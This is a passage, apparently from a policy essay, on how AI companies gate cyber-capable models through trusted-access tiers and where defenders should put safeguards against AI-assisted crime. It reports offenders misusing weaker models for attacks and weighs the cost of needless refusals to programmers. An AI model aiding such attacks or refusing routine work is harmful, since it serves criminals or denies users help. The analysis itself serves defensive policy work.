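|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers, including individuals | Responding to incidents and analysing malware |
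| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing as well |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Approved individuals and organisations | Confirming flaws, analysing malware and testing patches |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations at OpenAI's highest access level, with further approval | Investigating and reproducing flaws, and checking fixes |

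OpenAI's guide describes the arrangements for GPT-5.5, which is no longer the newest model. In August, the company divided its Daybreak programme into levels called Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In September, it limited the general version of GPT-6 Astra to defensive uses and began opening more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the most restricted model in November.

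Anthropic and OpenAI both leave routine programming open to everyone and ask for more proof of identity as the work gets closer to a real attack. Even after approval, Anthropic blocks prohibited uses for all participants (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*), and OpenAI forbids users to resell their access or test systems without permission. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists in Anthropic's scheme accept closer monitoring in exchange for having the filters removed.

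The most trusted users may gain permission more than skill. According to TrustList's product listing *GPT-6-Cyber*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, the harder of the two exploitation tests on which GPT-6 Astra was also scored. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. If OpenAI tested both models the same way, GPT-6 Astra, the general model, already has most of the ability, and safeguards keep the public from using it. Those safeguards then have to work every time, whereas the public couldn't use a model that OpenAI never offered them, even if a safeguard failed.

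TrustList also notes that organisations at OpenAI's highest level must use stronger login checks, which is sensible given how many customers have had their keys stolen.

Trusted access can leave out defenders who need it. A large bank has people who can fill in an application and describe its security work, but a small water company may have no security team. In September, OpenAI announced $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. This addresses the cost, but a small organisation still needs someone who can use the model and act on its findings.

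### The case for aiming at the hard steps

Withholding help with attacks while allowing help with letters is one version of a broader argument about where to put safeguards. The argument has four premises:

1. Some steps of a harmful project stay hard after AI has automated the others.
2. Offenders can't avoid those steps.
3. Defenders can act there.
4. Acting there costs less than restricting help with routine steps.

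If all four are true, defenders should concentrate on the hard steps and mostly leave routine help alone.

The first premise is true today of some steps, such as cashing out and finding an audience, but may not be for long. AISI expected its hardest simulated network to hold out much longer than it did. Rodriguez and colleagues argued in 2025 that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a "cost collapse" at the stages that used to need a lot of money, time or skill. If they are right, AI could change today's hard stages the most, and a defence that relies on their difficulty could be out of date within months.

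A step can also be hard because somebody else has to agree to it. A better model can write an exploit that nobody in the gang could, but it can't make a bank keep a customer who gets the bank fined. This kind of difficulty should last longer than a shortage of skill. It isn't permanent, because AI can also help offenders deceive the people whose agreement they need. It should last longest where the decision rests on records the offender doesn't control, such as a bank's own history of an account.

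Repeated tests on the same set of attacks, as Rodriguez and colleagues proposed, would also show defenders when a step has become easy. That would help only if organisations can change their defences about as fast as the models improve.

The second premise fails when offenders can switch to a different crime or another way of getting paid, as the dating studio and the cryptocurrency scammers did. It is most likely to hold for tasks that every version of a crime includes, such as cashing out.

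Agents may eventually run a whole project, from choosing the victim to moving the money. The police would then have no employees to arrest or persuade to talk. But the agent would still need a victim to pay, a bank to accept a transfer or a supplier to ship a parcel, so controls on payments and suppliers could stop it. For crimes that involve an outside organisation, the third premise is therefore more likely to hold than it seems.

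The case for aiming at the hard steps is much weaker for attackers who need nobody's consent after the break-in, such as a hacktivist who publishes stolen names or a spy who reads stolen files. Only the victim's own security and the AI company can interfere with them, and if they use an open-weight model, only the victim's security can.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Controls outside the model cause real problems, such as delays for bank customers and lost business for lawful online pharmacies. Restricting routine help would affect far more people, since hundreds of millions use AI for letters, research and programming. Payment firms can add up what they spend on fraud checks, but a programmer who gets a needless refusal usually gives up or tries another model, so much of the harm from refusals goes unrecorded. The invoice example suggests that the premise is true for very common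 requests. It may be false for some rare ones, such as detailed help with a dangerous virus, where a narrow classifier affects few honest people.

Even if all four premises are true, ignoring routine help can let more harmful projects succeed. In the ten-step example, AI that improved nine easy steps raised a project's chance of success from 19% to 46%. Defenders could undo most of that increase by cutting the hard step's chance of success from 50% to 25%, which would lower the project's chance to 23%. This works only if the offender can't keep retrying, which is another reason to prefer steps where a failed attempt has consequences, such as a frozen account.

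### The strongest models as a chokepoint

The best place to intervene might be the AI model itself, at least while only a few companies have the strongest models. A criminal who needs the latest abilities has few substitutes, and the company can see much of the misuse and cut off the user. A limit on a model can also affect intrusion, weapons research and surveillance at once, while a bank can stop one type of crime.

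The US government acted on this view in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. At the administration's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".

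Anthropic's cases give some support to tight limits on access, since offenders used the company's weaker models and the one who openly sought an unreleased model never got it. But offenders could still do a great deal with the weaker models, which they used for serious attacks. A rule that excludes foreigners would also exclude foreign hospitals and software maintainers, who need to fix the same flaws.

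Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on such restrictions. As capable models get cheaper to build, keeping the ability out of offenders' hands requires controlling more and more companies and people. If society depends on that control, it may be badly prepared when the control fails. They also warn that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts much of this but sees a use for temporary limits. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when a new ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. Society can use this time to prepare, because the leading companies' progress shows what everyone will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, AISI's estimate of the gap between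 closed and open-weight models suggests a buffer of four to seven months.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, describes what such preparation could involve. Society can make a harmful use of AI less likely, stop it from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. Against phishing fraud, for example, an email provider could block the messages, the victim's company could confirm unusual payments by phone, and a bank could refund the money. Bernardi and colleagues see these measures as a complement to limits on models, which will become less practical as more developers can build models with the same abilities.

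A buffer helps only if defenders use it. If they fixed 5% of the remaining dangerous weaknesses each month, to use invented figures, they would have fixed 26% after six months and 46% after a year. Doubling the monthly rate to 10% would help about as much as doubling the buffer, since they would then fix 47% in six months. But if the stricter rules that lengthened the buffer to a year also shut out so many defenders that the monthly rate fell to 2.5%, they would still fix only 26%. People who want tight access and people who want wide access for defenders are therefore disagreeing partly about how much each restriction slows repairs, which nobody has measured.

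Claims Journal reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and the company thinks the true number is much higher. Yet in October Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Fixing flaws takes far longer than finding them. Martin notes that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. This is a reason to keep some limits on the strongest models while defenders catch up, as long as defenders can use those models themselves.

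How long providers keep a limit should depend on what can be done after it fails. A bank can refund a fraud victim, and a company can often restore its files from a backup. A deliberately caused epidemic has no comparable remedy, and better defences against one could take years to build. Keeping limits on help with the most dangerous biological work is therefore valuable even if it gains only a few months, and it makes sense to accept that some legitimate researchers will have to prove who they are.
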